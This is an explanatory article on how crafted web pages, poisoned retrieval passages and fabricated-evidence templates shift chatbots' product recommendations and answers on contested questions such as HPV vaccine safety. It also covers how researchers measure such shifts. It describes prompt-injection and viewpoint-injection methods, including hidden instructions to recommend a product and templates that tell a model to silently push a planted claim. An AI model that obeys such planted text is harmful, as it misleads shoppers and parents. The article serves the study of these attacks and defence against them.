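# How adversarial inputs shift language models' recommendations and their answers to contested factual questions

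## What does it mean to shift a model's stance, and how can outsiders do it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity run on these models. People ask them which laptop to buy or whether a news story is true. The answers depend on the question, the documents the chatbot looks up, and instructions its operator wrote in advance. Anyone who can add to one of these can try to steer the answer. Researchers call text or an image crafted for this purpose an adversarial input.

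A model's answer depends on both its training and its context. Training sets the model's parameters, the large collection of numbers that turns input into output, and these stay the same across conversations until the developer releases a new version. The context is everything the model reads before it answers. An outsider can in principle influence either, since developers train models partly on text from the public web. The attacks described here change only the context. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attack named Ghostwriter, explicitly excludes any method that retrains the model or edits its parameters.

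A model's stance is the position it expresses in an answer, such as which product it ranks first or how far it supports a claim. The word implies nothing about inner belief. Yang and colleagues give a definition of a successful shift that fits most attacks of this kind. Let S be the viewpoint an attacker wants to spread, Q the user's question and M(Q) the answer the model would ordinarily give. The attacker rewrites S into a more convincing form, S′, and wraps it together with the question in a template T. The model then reads T(S′, Q), while the user knows only about Q. Write V(S, R) for a score of how strongly an answer R supports S. On questions that touch the topic, the attacker wants

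V(S, M(T(S′, Q))) > V(S, M(Q)),

and on all other questions the answers should stay roughly as they were. The condition about other questions is there for concealment. A chatbot that brought up the same camera when someone asked about tax returns would soon give the attacker away.

Models also pick their words partly at random, so a shopper who asks the same question twice may get two different camera recommendations. A shift therefore usually means that the model gives some answer more often, and rarely that it goes from never giving that answer to always giving it.

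### A camera and a vaccine

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) describes experiments on Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot with web search. The researchers put up web pages for invented cameras, then asked Copilot to recommend a camera from among these and real ones from brands such as Nikon. Some of the pages for invented cameras carried a message addressed to the model. The researchers disclosed their results to the affected companies in March 2024.

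*Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) uses the question of whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents to illustrate an attack built from true but one-sided passages. The vaccine protects against human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer. In the paper's example, the undisturbed answer cites a safety record established through clinical trials and monitoring across millions of doses. The manipulated answer still calls the vaccine generally safe, but adds that some experts are concerned about persistent fatigue and possible long-term effects. A parent who asked the question and saw only the manipulated answer would have nothing to compare it with.

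The shopper is choosing a product. People want different things from a camera, so several answers can be good, though some are plainly bad, such as the camera that does not exist. The parent is asking about a settled fact that someone disputes. Whether governments should impose stricter carbon regulations is an open question that depends partly on values, and Wu and Saxena remark that even what counts as a balanced answer to it is a matter of perspective. The term "contested question" covers both the vaccine and the carbon rules, because sources disagree about each.

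OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, sets different defaults for different kinds of question. On factual questions, the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources. On matters of taste, it can chat and respect the user's preference, and on most moral questions it should lay out the relevant context without taking a side. Choosing a camera is partly a question of fact and partly a matter of taste.

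These differences matter less to an attacker than to anyone judging the answer. Wu and Saxena list the vaccine, the carbon rules and the safety of cryptocurrency investments as targets for the same method. But giving both sides equal space may produce a good answer about the carbon rules and a misleading one about the vaccine, where it makes the objections seem better supported than they are.

### The parts of the context and who can write to them

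OpenAI's specification divides a conversation into messages and labels each with its source: OpenAI, the developer of the application, the user, the model (whose earlier replies stay in the conversation) or a tool such as a web browser. Software then converts the messages into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, for the model to process. Each part of the context has a usual author, but other people can also get text into most parts.

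| Part of the context | Who usually writes it | A way into the camera answer | A way into the vaccine answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions, usually unseen by the user) | The operator of the chatbot | A stranger publishes a "camera adviser" with a brand preference written in | A campaigner publishes a "parents' health helper" with a slant written in |
| User message | The user | The shopper clicks a link that fills in the question for them | The parent pastes in a forum post and asks about it |
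| Earlier turns | The user and the model | A favourable answer about one brand stays in view | The forum post stays in view after the subject has moved on |
| Stored memories | The chatbot, from past conversations | A planted note says that the shopper trusts one brand | A planted note says that the parent distrusts health agencies |
| Retrieved pages | Anyone who publishes on the web or in the document collection | The maker edits its product page, or a rival calls the product unsafe | Someone edits an encyclopaedia entry or sets up a deceptive news site |
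| Descriptions and results of plugins (outside programs that the model can call) | Outside developers | A shop words its plugin's description so that the model picks it | A pressure group offers a plugin for looking up side effects |
| Images and files | Whoever made them | The maker alters a product photo | A leaflet contains text meant for the model |

Outsiders can write a model's system prompt by building their own assistant on top of it. Yang and colleagues point out that platforms such as Poe host assistants built this way on commercial models, and that end users cannot inspect their system prompts. Insiders can also change a system prompt. Yang and colleagues cite xAI's chatbot Grok, where one employee's change to the system prompt in May 2025 led to politically biased answers for millions of users.

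AI companies do not want their models to trust all these parts equally. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool outputs, attached files, images and quoted text have no authority by default. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's corresponding document, distinguishes operators and users, whose instructions carry weight, from "conversational inputs" such as documents and search results. If a user shares an email that contains an order, Claude should note the order but not carry it out just because it is in the email.

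Both documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification. It also warns developers that distinguishing a malicious instruction from a genuine one can be extremely difficult for a model when nothing marks the outside text as untrusted.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the ranking of roles is a framework for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. A misleading statement about a vaccine is not an instruction, so the ranking doesn't guard against it. The page that carries the statement has no authority to give commands, but the chatbot fetched the page to learn from it, and treating its contents "as information" is what the person who planted the statement hopes for. Anthropic does ask for scepticism towards low-quality websites, but that requires judging each source, which a ranking of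 roles can't do.

### How a stranger's page gets into the answer

Outsiders can reach retrieved pages more easily than any other part of the context, because these pages often come from the open web. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents when a question is asked and uses them to answer it. Wu and Saxena describe the usual three-step design.

1. **Embed the question.** An encoder turns the question q into a list of numbers, E(q), called an embedding. It has already done the same for every passage d in the collection. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
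2. **Fetch the nearest passages.** The retriever compares the question with each passage by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, E(q)·E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖), and returns the k passages with the highest scores.
3. **Answer from them.** The system puts these passages and the question into one prompt, and the model writes its answer from that.

The score in step 2 measures how close a passage is to the question, not whether it is true or expert. Since k is fixed, every passage that an attacker gets into the top k pushes another one out. If k is five and three of the passages retrieved for the parent's question focus on reports of side effects, the answer will probably emphasize side effects too, whatever the thousands of other passages in the collection contain. According to *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), RAG makes answers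 more factual but also widens the trust boundary, because anything the retriever can fetch can influence the answer.

Chatbots with web search work similarly, but a search engine retrieves the text. When the shopper asks about two cameras, the model sends a query for each. The engine returns either whole pages or short snippets, and the model uses them to write its recommendation. In an example from Nestaas and colleagues, the model receives two snippets in the same search-result format. One is from Sony's site and describes an image sensor, and the other is from the researchers' own site and opens with an instruction to the model about what to recommend.

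An attacker has to get a passage retrieved and then have it influence the model's answer. Nestaas and colleagues studied only the second step, the effect of a page once the search engine has returned it. They assume that ordinary search engine optimisation could get a page returned. In most of their tests they told the chatbot to search their site by name, which they concede real users are unlikely to do.

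### What the attacker knows and controls

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, what they can see and what they can change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a vocabulary for describing threat models, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). One of its classifications ranges from white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, to black-box attackers, who have only limited access, according to CADE's summary, *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*.

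An attacker with white-box access to a language model has its parameters, as does anyone who downloads an openly released model. The attacker can calculate how small changes to the input would alter the output, and search for a string that pushes the answer in the desired direction. Kumar and Lakkaraju used white-box access in 2024 to raise a product's ranking, but Nestaas and colleagues note that they did not test the method on any search engine in public use, where outsiders cannot see the parameters. A black-box attacker writes some text, checks the chatbot's answer, and tries again. A camera maker who wants to influence a commercial chatbot normally has only black-box access.

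Black-box attackers can shift a model's stance with little access. In the threat model of Yang and colleagues, the attacker controls the planted text and at least one channel into the model's context, and knows the topic but not necessarily what the victim will ask.

With RAG, it also matters whether the attacker can change documents already in the collection. Topic-FlipRAG, a 2025 attack that Wu and Saxena use as their point of comparison, rewrites existing documents to shift the answer towards a chosen opinion. This requires write access to the collection and some knowledge of the subject. Wu and Saxena instead consider an attacker who posts new passages on open sites and waits for them to be added to the collection. Anyone with a blog could try this to influence the answer to the parent's question.

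### Disclose, obey, cite, accept

Attackers also want different things from the model, and Yang and colleagues sum up the differences in a verb apiece.

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model disclose information that its developer trained it to withhold. The attacker does not much care what form the reply takes. Jailbreaks have little to do with shoppers or parents, because the attacker is usually the person who asks for the information and receives it.

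In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model was only meant to read. If the model obeys them, it carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. For example, a page about cameras might contain an order to forward the shopper's emails.

In RAG poisoning, the attacker plants documents and puts most of the effort into getting them retrieved. The model then typically quotes the planted document or attributes the claim to it, as it would with any other source, so the parent at least has a chance to see where the worry about fatigue came from.

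In Ghostwriter, a form of viewpoint injection, the attacker tries to get the model to *accept* a claim. The attacker supports the claim with invented statistics and case studies, hoping the model will present it as its own analysis without citing a source. "Accept" describes how the answer reads. Yang and colleagues also mention a fifth verb, *recall*, for attacks that put a substitute fact into the context for the model to repeat, which rarely triggers a refusal.

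In practice the categories overlap. Ghostwriter's template, for example, contains both invented evidence and instructions to check silently whether a question bears on the topic and, if so, to lead with the planted claim. Yang and colleagues argue that the user's own task stays intact and that the template only pushes the model to use the evidence while answering. This does differ from an order to forward emails, but because the evidence and instructions arrive together, the attack's success alone cannot show how much each contributed.

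The camera attack of Nestaas and colleagues also leaves the user's task intact, since the shopper still gets a recommendation, but it relies mainly on hidden instructions. The researchers describe their method as a mixture of prompt injection, persuasion and "black-hat" search engine optimisation (tricks that search engines forbid), and they report that misinformation without any instruction can also work. Wu and Saxena's vaccine passages are hard to classify for a different reason. The attacker inserts them through RAG poisoning, but they contain no falsehoods for the model to cite, and the aim is to slant the whole answer.

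Much of the overlap arises because "poisoning" describes how text gets into the context, while "obey" and "accept" describe what the text is supposed to do there. Yang and colleagues treat retrieval purely as a way to deliver text, which makes it easier to keep the two apart. For example, the camera maker's page reaches the shopper's chatbot through a web search. The maker may have added an order in white letters on a white background for the model to obey, or invented test results for it to accept or to cite with a link to the page. One page can contain all of these, along with ordinary advertising copy that the maker wrote for human readers but that may also sway the model.

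## How is a change of stance measured?

To measure a change of stance, researchers ask a model the same question with and without the crafted text, score each answer numerically and compare the scores. They need both answers because a shopping chatbot that reads a page with a hidden instruction and recommends the camera sold there might have recommended that camera anyway. Scoring is fairly easy for a list of cameras and much harder for three paragraphs about a vaccine.

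### Counting recommendations

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave Llama-2, an openly released model from Meta, a catalogue of ten invented coffee machines and asked it for an affordable one. One machine's entry contained a crafted string. A program ranked the products by the order in which their names first appeared in the reply. Any product left out was ranked below tenth place.

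Researchers can summarise such ranks by the fraction of runs in which the target product comes first (the first-place share), comes third or better (the top-three share) or appears at all (the mention rate). An average rank is harder to interpret because it depends on the number given to absent products. If an absent product counts as eleventh, moving from absent to third gains eight places, while moving from second to first gains only one, though first place may be worth more to the seller.

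A model can mention a product often without ranking it first. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, collected requests for advice from Reddit and the products that other users named in reply. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to list up to 40 plausible products for each laptop request. At least one of the products named on Reddit appeared in 95.5% of the lists. When the model had to choose from those lists, it picked one of the Reddit products only 47.0% of the time. A crafted page could likewise get a camera named more often without making it the top choice.

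Inferring a product's rank from the text of a reply can also go wrong. For example, a reply may name a camera first to warn against it. Hallak and colleagues acknowledge that their extraction method can pick up an alternative mentioned in passing instead of the product the model recommended.

Many papers report a "success rate", which means little without its definition. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025), the attack that rewrites documents already in a collection, counts any rise in a document's ranking for a question as a retrieval success. In one test on passages chosen for their low rankings, the attack succeeded 99.29% of the time and raised the passages by 521 places on average, but only 18.35% reached the top 50. In the paper's experiments on answers, the model reads only the top three.

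### Repeated runs and shuffled lists

Since answers vary from run to run, one answer with the crafted text and one without prove very little. Kumar and Lakkaraju ran each condition 200 times. To see what 200 runs can establish, take an invented example in which a camera comes first in 8 of 200 runs without the crafted page and in 122 of 200 runs with it. The shares are p₀ = 0.04 and p₁ = 0.61, a rise of 57 percentage points. The usual approximate 95% interval for a difference between two shares is

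(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ ),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of runs. Here that gives 0.57 ± 0.07, or about 50 to 64 points. With 20 runs in each condition, and first place in 1 before and 12 after, the rise would be 55 points but the interval would stretch from about 32 to 78.

This interval covers only the random variation in one model's answers to one question from one set of pages. A study that asks 150 questions three times each has 450 answers, but answers to the same question tend to be similar, so treating all 450 as independent would make the interval too narrow. To avoid this, Hallak and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling whole requests, each with all its answers.

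The order of the list matters too. Hallak and colleagues showed models pairs of cars, each pair in both orders, and asked which car suited the request better. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, chose the first car listed in both orders in 94 of 367 trials (25.6%). If an experimenter always puts the crafted page at the top, some of the apparent gain may come from its position.

Testing with the list in a fixed order can also make an attack look more reliable than it is. Kumar and Lakkaraju optimised a string that lifted an $89 coffee machine from its usual second place to first while the list stayed in one order. When they shuffled the ten machines for each of 200 runs, using the same shuffled order with and without the string, the string lowered the machine's rank about as often as it raised it. The string for a $199 machine that Llama-2 almost never recommended still raised that machine's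 rank in about 40% of runs and made no difference in nearly all the others. Both strings did better when the researchers also shuffled the list during optimisation. A seller can't control which other pages a search engine returns, or in what order, so the shuffled test is closer to what the seller would face.

### Scoring an answer to a disputed question

A text's stance can be graded on a Likert scale, a short row of steps from strong opposition to strong support that survey researchers often use to measure opinions. This works for an answer about a vaccine, which has no rank to measure. *Topic-FlipRAG* uses a three-step version, on which the language model Qwen2.5-72B labels each answer 0 for opposing, 1 for neutral or 2 for supporting. It uses a seven-point scale for the people who read the answers.

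A three-step scale is too coarse to capture some changes. The manipulated answer about the HPV vaccine still called it generally safe, so it would probably score 2 for the claim that the vaccine is safe, the same as the answer given without manipulation. But the doubts it included might discourage a parent from having their child vaccinated.

Yang and colleagues use the Viewpoint Support Score to measure the effect of Ghostwriter, their attack that uses invented evidence. GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge, reads the attacker's claim and the chatbot's answer, then scores the answer from 1 (contradicts the claim) to 10 (supports it completely). The judge must consider whether the answer keeps to the claim's position, but also whether it offers data, authoritative sources or statistics, and whether its tone is neutral and academic.

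The score therefore mixes stance with presentation. A blunt statement that a vaccine is dangerous could score lower than the same opinion with three made-up statistics attached, and Ghostwriter supplies such statistics. This is partly justified, since a falsehood that looks well documented may persuade more people than a blunt one. But a rise from 7 to 9 may mean that the answer has become more partisan or only that it cites more apparent evidence.

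Blocked requests can also make the average score a poor summary of the actual answers. If a safety filter stops the input, Yang and colleagues record a 1, as though the chatbot had contradicted the claim. In one test on GPT-5.4, the average was 7.15, although 23 of 33 attacked answers scored 8 or higher.

To check the judge, 20 people rated 30 answers, some ordinary and some attacked. Their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at r = 0.955, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. This is strong agreement, but a mixture of ordinary and attacked answers makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the answers deserve a 2 and half a 9, and that the people and the judge each stray from these values independently, with a standard deviation of one point. Within each half, their ratings would have nothing to do with each other. Across all the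 answers, the correlation would still be

3.5² / (3.5² + 1²) ≈ 0.92,

because each group lies 3.5 points from the overall mean. The check is good evidence that GPT-4o can tell endorsement from rejection, and weak evidence that a difference between 8.2 and 8.8 means anything.

### The polarization score

An LLM judge has to read every text it scores, which is slow for a large collection that keeps changing. Wu and Saxena instead compute a polarization score from embeddings like those a retriever uses. The idea comes from *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to detect automatically whether search results favour one side of a debate.

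The calculation starts from several anchor passages that take different positions on the same question. Wu and Saxena had a language model write eight for each question. An encoder turns each anchor into an embedding eⱼ. Because the anchors share a topic, the biggest differences among their embeddings should come from stance, so the next step is to find the direction along which the embeddings vary most.

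Let ē be the average of the J embeddings and u a direction, meaning a vector of length 1. The position of anchor j along that direction is uᵀeⱼ, and the variance of these positions is

(1/J) Σⱼ (uᵀ(eⱼ − ē))² = uᵀCu, with C = (1/J) Σⱼ (eⱼ − ē)(eⱼ − ē)ᵀ.

C is the covariance matrix of the anchors. To make uᵀCu as large as possible while u keeps length 1, set the derivative of uᵀCu − λ(uᵀu − 1) to zero. The result is

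Cu = λu,

so u must be an eigenvector of C, a direction that C stretches or shrinks but does not turn. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ shows that the variance along u equals λ. The best direction is therefore the eigenvector with the largest λ, which statisticians call the leading principal component. The polarization score of any passage d is its position along this direction:

PS(d) = uᵀE(d).

If u solves the equation, −u does too, so the choice of positive end is arbitrary. Someone has to read an anchor or two to find out which side of the debate that end represents.

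In an invented example, the chatbot retrieves three passages about the vaccine, scored 0.28, −0.42 and 0.05 on a scale where passages that stress side effects lie at the positive end. Their mean is −0.03. An attacker then adds a passage scored 0.50 to the collection, and it replaces the −0.42 passage among the three retrieved. The mean rises to 0.28, a shift of about 0.31 towards side effects. Wu and Saxena call such a shift epistemic bias. They also measure it for the answer, by subtracting the answer's score before the attack from its score after.

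Researchers who measure a shift in stance don't have to decide what a neutral answer would be. However, a correction and a distortion can get the same score. If a health agency added accurate passages to a collection full of rumours, the score would change just as it does under an attack.

The geometry also limits how much scores can differ. Because u has length 1,

|PS(d₁) − PS(d₂)| ≤ ‖E(d₁) − E(d₂)‖.

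Passages with nearby embeddings must have similar scores, so lightly rewording a passage changes its score very little. But if the encoder placed "the vaccine is safe" close to "the vaccine is not safe", these opposite claims would also get similar scores.

A more important assumption is that stance is the largest difference among the anchors. If the critical anchors were personal stories and the supportive ones were summaries of trials, u would partly separate stories from summaries. Positions in some disputes also can't be placed on a single line. For example, a person may oppose a carbon regulation because it goes too far or because it does too little. Wu and Saxena argue that most open debates are between support and opposition, and that evidence and framing only affect how someone argues for a side.

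Ziems and colleagues tested how well such scores sort articles by viewpoint. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote eight articles for each debate question, four per side, and the researchers checked whether the two sides received scores of opposite sign. Because the sign is arbitrary, they matched signs to sides in whichever way gave the higher accuracy. Across 124 encoders, accuracy averaged about 86% and ranged from 73% to 95%. Random guessing would average about 64% under this rule with eight articles, so the worst encoder did only a little better than chance.

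Wu and Saxena used the encoder that performed best in that test, sentence-t5-xl. They asked GPT-5.2 to rate 350 passages on 50 questions, using a seven-point Likert scale, and compared its ratings with the polarization scores. The average Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree, was 0.91.

### Models that grade models

In that comparison, one language model wrote the anchors, a second embedded the texts and a third supplied the ratings. Wu and Saxena justify the ratings by citing a comparison with human annotators in the *Topic-FlipRAG* paper, but the judge there was Qwen2.5-72B, not GPT-5.2. If these models made the same errors about what counts as support, their scores could still correlate closely, and the correlation would not reveal the errors.

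Other judges give some reassurance about the Viewpoint Support Score. Yang and colleagues had four models score GPT-4o's answers to questions on the same 100 claims. Three of them gave these averages:

| Judge | Average without attack | Average with attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.09 | 8.77 | 6.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 8.96 | 7.02 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 1.94 | 6.92 | 4.98 |

All four judges found a shift of more than 4.9 points. An older classifier, trained to detect whether one text follows from another, also gave higher scores after the attack. Claude's scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.90, but Claude scored the attacked answers almost two points lower on average. Two judges can therefore rank answers almost identically but differ on how far the answers moved, so it makes little sense to compare an 8.8 from one paper with a 6.9 from another that used a different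 judge.

Automated judges can be less reliable on related tasks. When Yang and colleagues asked 20 people to sort 30 answers produced under attack into safe and unsafe, the people called 76.7% unsafe, while Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged 56.7%. The classifier agreed with the people on 70% of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is complete, was 0.426.

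Writing style can change a judge's score even when the meaning stays the same. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) changed features such as length and tone while trying to preserve what each answer said. More than 65% of the answers then scored higher, and scores rose by one to two points on a nine-point scale. The judges included o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, and different judges responded to different changes. The researchers searched for the edits that raised each judge's scores most, so ordinary variation in style should usually matter less. The judges rated quality rather than stance, but instructions that mention evidence and academic tone give a judge an explicit reason to respond to style.

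A style effect of one or two points is too small to explain a shift of five to seven points on its own, but it could easily account for a half-point gap between two attacks or two models.

Some attacks also use the measure by which researchers later grade them. In one version of Ghostwriter, GPT-4o-mini keeps rewriting the attacker's claim until a judge gives it at least 8 on the same criteria later used to grade the chatbot's answer. Wu and Saxena choose their adversarial passages by polarization score and then report the effect as a change in polarization score. In both cases, the attack may exploit quirks of the measure as well as change the answer. Such quirks can't fully explain Ghostwriter's results, because a second version, which replaces the loop with a model fine-tuned on 100 examples, generally got higher scores. Human ratings of a larger and more varied set of answers would be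 the most direct way to find out how much the overlap matters.

### What happens without an attack

Models give bad product advice even without an attack, so a bad recommendation after an attack does not by itself show that the attack caused it. For 149 ordinary car requests with an explicit drivetrain or transmission requirement, Hallak and colleagues checked 3,129 recommendations from seven models against official records and manufacturers' specifications. They confirmed 34 conflicts with what the user had asked for. Mistral-14B accounted for 17 of these, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus had none. These counts are minimums because the researchers could settle only 390 cases with the evidence they had, and they did not check price or other requirements.

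Hallak and colleagues also tested whether models would switch away from their own recommendations. For 150 car requests, they showed each model its own recommendation beside a car from the Reddit replies, without saying where either came from. They counted a switch only if the model preferred the Reddit car in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B switched in 1.9% of eligible trials and GPT-5.4 in 6.5%, with four other models in between. In a separate test on laptops, GPT-5.4 switched in 11.0% of trials and Claude Opus 4.8 in 10.2%. Llama-3.1-8B's low rate doesn't show that its advice was good, because it often picked whichever car came first, and those trials didn't count as switches. A switch also doesn't show that the first recommendation was bad, because the Reddit replies are not a verified list of good cars.

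Search results gave a clearer standard. In each of 500 product searches, the models saw one product that people had labeled an exact match and three they had labeled irrelevant. Claude missed the match in 26.4% of searches and GPT-5 in 29.8%, while random choice would miss it in 75%. Shortened product titles, wrong labels and unreadable replies may account for some of the misses. If Claude were attacked in the same test and chose an irrelevant product in 35% of searches, the attack would have added about 9 percentage points to the 26.4% it missed without one.

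Answers to disputed questions also need a baseline. *Topic-FlipRAG* takes the absolute difference between an answer's score before and after the attack, on the scale from 0 to 2. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the average difference was 0.49. But repeated answers with no attack differed by 0.24, so the paper subtracts this baseline and reports the remaining 0.25.

Absolute differences between scores make random variation look like a change of stance. Suppose that, without an attack, half of a model's answers are neutral (scored 1) and half are supportive (scored 2). Two of these answers will differ by 0.5 on average, although the model's typical stance hasn't changed. Subtracting this 0.5 as a baseline can then hide a real effect. If an attack made every answer supportive, attacked and unattacked answers would also differ by 0.5 on average, so the subtraction would leave zero even though the average score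 had risen from 1.5 to 2. Comparing average scores with and without the attack, and keeping the sign of the difference, avoids both errors.

The wording of the questions can also shift the baseline. Yang and colleagues built two collections of misleading claims with matching questions. Without any attack, GPT-4o's answers averaged 1.88 on the Viewpoint Support Score in one collection and 3.57 in the other. The researchers attribute part of this gap to questions in the second collection that began with "why" or "how" and took the claim for granted. Using the first collection's baseline to measure an attack on the second would overstate the attack's effect by about 1.7 points, because it would include the difference due to the questions and claims themselves.

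## When is a changed answer a fault?

A higher score shows that new text changed an answer, but the change may have been correct. If a camera maker recalls a model because its battery overheats, a chatbot that reads the notice should stop recommending that camera. If a regulator withdraws a batch of vaccine, the chatbot should tell a parent who asks about it. Chatbots look things up so that their answers can change in this way. We therefore need a standard for how much a text should change an answer before we can call a shift manipulation.

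Probability theory supplies one. Let H be a claim, such as "this camera suits the shopper best", and t the text that the model reads. By Bayes' rule,

P(H | t) / P(not H | t) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(t | H) / P(t | not H).

The first factor on the right is the odds of the claim before reading. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how much more likely the model would be to come across this text if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent laboratory names a camera best in its class 60% of the time when the camera is the best and 10% of the time when it isn't. The ratio is 6, so even odds become six to one. A maker calls its own camera the best whether or not it is, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds should barely change.

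The ratio helps show where three simpler tests work and where they fail, although nobody expects a chatbot to do this calculation, and a recommendation also depends on what the shopper wants.

### The same facts in different words

Under the invariance test, an answer should not change when only the presentation changes. If t and t′ state the same facts, then every answer a should be equally likely after either:

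P(a | t) = P(a | t′).

By this test, a camera should be ranked first equally often whether an engineer or an advertising agency wrote its page, as long as the sensor, battery and price are the same. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* found that seven models, including GPT-5.4, often fail it. A change caused by a hidden instruction to recommend the camera is also a fault, because deleting the instruction doesn't change the camera. Likewise, a parent asking about the vaccine should get the same advice whether a leaflet reports that 1 person in 10,000 had a serious reaction or that 9,999 in 10,000 had none.

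Irrelevant evidence shouldn't affect a model's confidence in its answers either, but *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that it lowered confidence on every measure except one. Some of the drops were marginal.

The invariance test counts a changed answer as a fault when only the presentation has changed, which is a mistake if the presentation is itself evidence. For example, two shops might list identical specifications for a camera, but one misspells the brand name and runs a countdown clock beside the price. A sensible adviser would steer the shopper away from that shop, and the test would count this as a fault. The test also doesn't apply to text that changes the facts presented, so it can't catch invented test results or a one-sided selection of true reports about a vaccine.

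### Who wrote it, and why

Under the source test, a model should weigh a text by how reliable its author is and how much of a stake its author has in the answer. A review from a magazine that buys its own test cameras should count for more than the manufacturer's claims, and a medical regulator's guidance for more than an anonymous blog.

A statement's reliability depends on what it claims as well as who makes it. A camera maker is an excellent source for its camera's weight, which any buyer can check, but a poor one for whether the camera is better than a Nikon. A statement can also be more credible because it goes against the source's interest. A vaccine's manufacturer has an interest in keeping quiet about side effects, so if it reports one, the report deserves more weight than the same report from a competitor.

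Some text should make a model trust its author less. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a blog comment promotes a cryptocurrency and includes a note telling language models that the comment is relevant and not spam. The model is supposed to classify it as spam. People who write honest comments rarely address the software that will sort them, so such a note is more likely to appear in spam than in an honest comment. Similarly, a hidden instruction telling chatbots to recommend a camera is a reason to doubt the rest of the page it appears on.

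But an assistant has to weigh a page's content as well as its source. Suppose the owners of a new camera discover that its shutter fails after six months, and post dated photographs on a small forum weeks before any magazine notices. Because the forum has no reputation, an assistant applying the source test would discount the page the shopper most needs. An attacker can also exploit a trusted page's reputation by editing it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company's internal wiki, after someone has altered the page so that it calls for disabling two-factor authentication. The assistant should question the page even though the user vouched for it.

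### True passages that mislead

A set of passages can mislead even when each one is true and is written by an honest author, because someone chose which to include. Under the balance test, an answer is faulty if passages on one side have displaced those on the other.

Suppose a million adolescents receive the HPV vaccine, and one in a thousand would develop persistent fatigue within a year anyway (both figures are invented). About 1,000 of them will develop it after vaccination even if the vaccine plays no part. Three true stories of fatigue after vaccination are therefore easy to find whether or not the vaccine is safe, so their ratio is close to 1. A trial comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated adolescents would come out differently if the vaccine caused fatigue, so its ratio can be far from 1. If the chatbot retrieves five passages and the three stories displace the trial, the parent loses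 the evidence that bears most on the question.

Complaints about cameras work the same way. A popular camera attracts hundreds of complaints just because many people own it. A rival could circulate five genuine ones, and they wouldn't tell the shopper how often the camera fails.

The balance test gives the wrong result when one side deserves most of the space in an answer. If nine of ten retrieved passages reflect the trials and one raises doubts, an attacker can add passages that raise doubts until they make up five of the ten, and the answer would then score better on the balance test. An answer about the recalled camera would also fail the test if it left out the case for keeping the camera.

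### Is every deliberate shift an attack?

Wu and Saxena, whose attack uses true but one-sided passages, take as their baseline the mix of passages that the system would retrieve without the attacker, so they don't have to decide what a balanced mix would be. They argue that anyone who deliberately shifts that mix is mounting an attack, whichever way they shift it. They describe the threat as an outsider covertly changing the distribution of retrieved stances without authorisation.

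This makes sense for the carbon rules, because people who will never agree on the right mix of passages can still object when a company secretly changes it. An operator can also look for sudden changes without deciding who is right. Permission also matters regardless of the result. For example, a stranger who breaks into a hospital's records to correct a spelling mistake has still tampered with them.

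The main objection is that the existing mix may already be slanted. It depends on who published most, whose pages a retriever favours and possibly what earlier attackers planted. A slanted mix also tends to produce slanted answers even without an attack. In Wu and Saxena's experiments, unattacked answers had polarization scores close to those of the passages they were based on.

Suppose campaigners flood a collection with rumours about the vaccine and shift the average score by 0.3, then a health agency posts trial results that shift it back by 0.3. Measured from the day before each change, both count as attacks, even though the average ends where it began. If measurement starts between the two changes, only the health agency's post counts as an attack.

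Wu and Saxena could reply that the agency is not covert, because it signs its pages. That seems right, but it makes secrecy the offence, and their formal definition includes only the shift. The word "unauthorised" helps them less, because their attacker only posts on open sites, where nobody authorises ordinary posts either.

This attacker does conceal that many passages have one author. In the experiments, a language model writes ten passages that share a stance but vary in evidence, framing and style. If ten independent writers each gave a reason to double the odds of a claim, the odds would rise by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ten versions of one person's view should count for little more than one, apart from any new evidence they cite. A chatbot that treats them as ten independent views makes a mistake whichever side they support, which is a reason to object to a disguised campaign even when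 its claims are true.

The paper offers some evidence that its starting mix of passages was fairly even. Wu and Saxena compared the retrieved passages with the eight anchor passages, which span both sides of each question. Across 452 questions, the mean scores of the two sets differed by no more than 0.02 on average. This result covers one collection of Wikipedia pages, and an even mix can still be wrong. Wu and Saxena list vaccine safety beside climate policy among "genuinely contested" questions. They also write that an attacker has little true material to use where there is firm factual consensus, as on well-established medical treatments. The answer they obtained about the HPV vaccine without an attack suggests that the vaccine is closer to those treatments than to climate policy.

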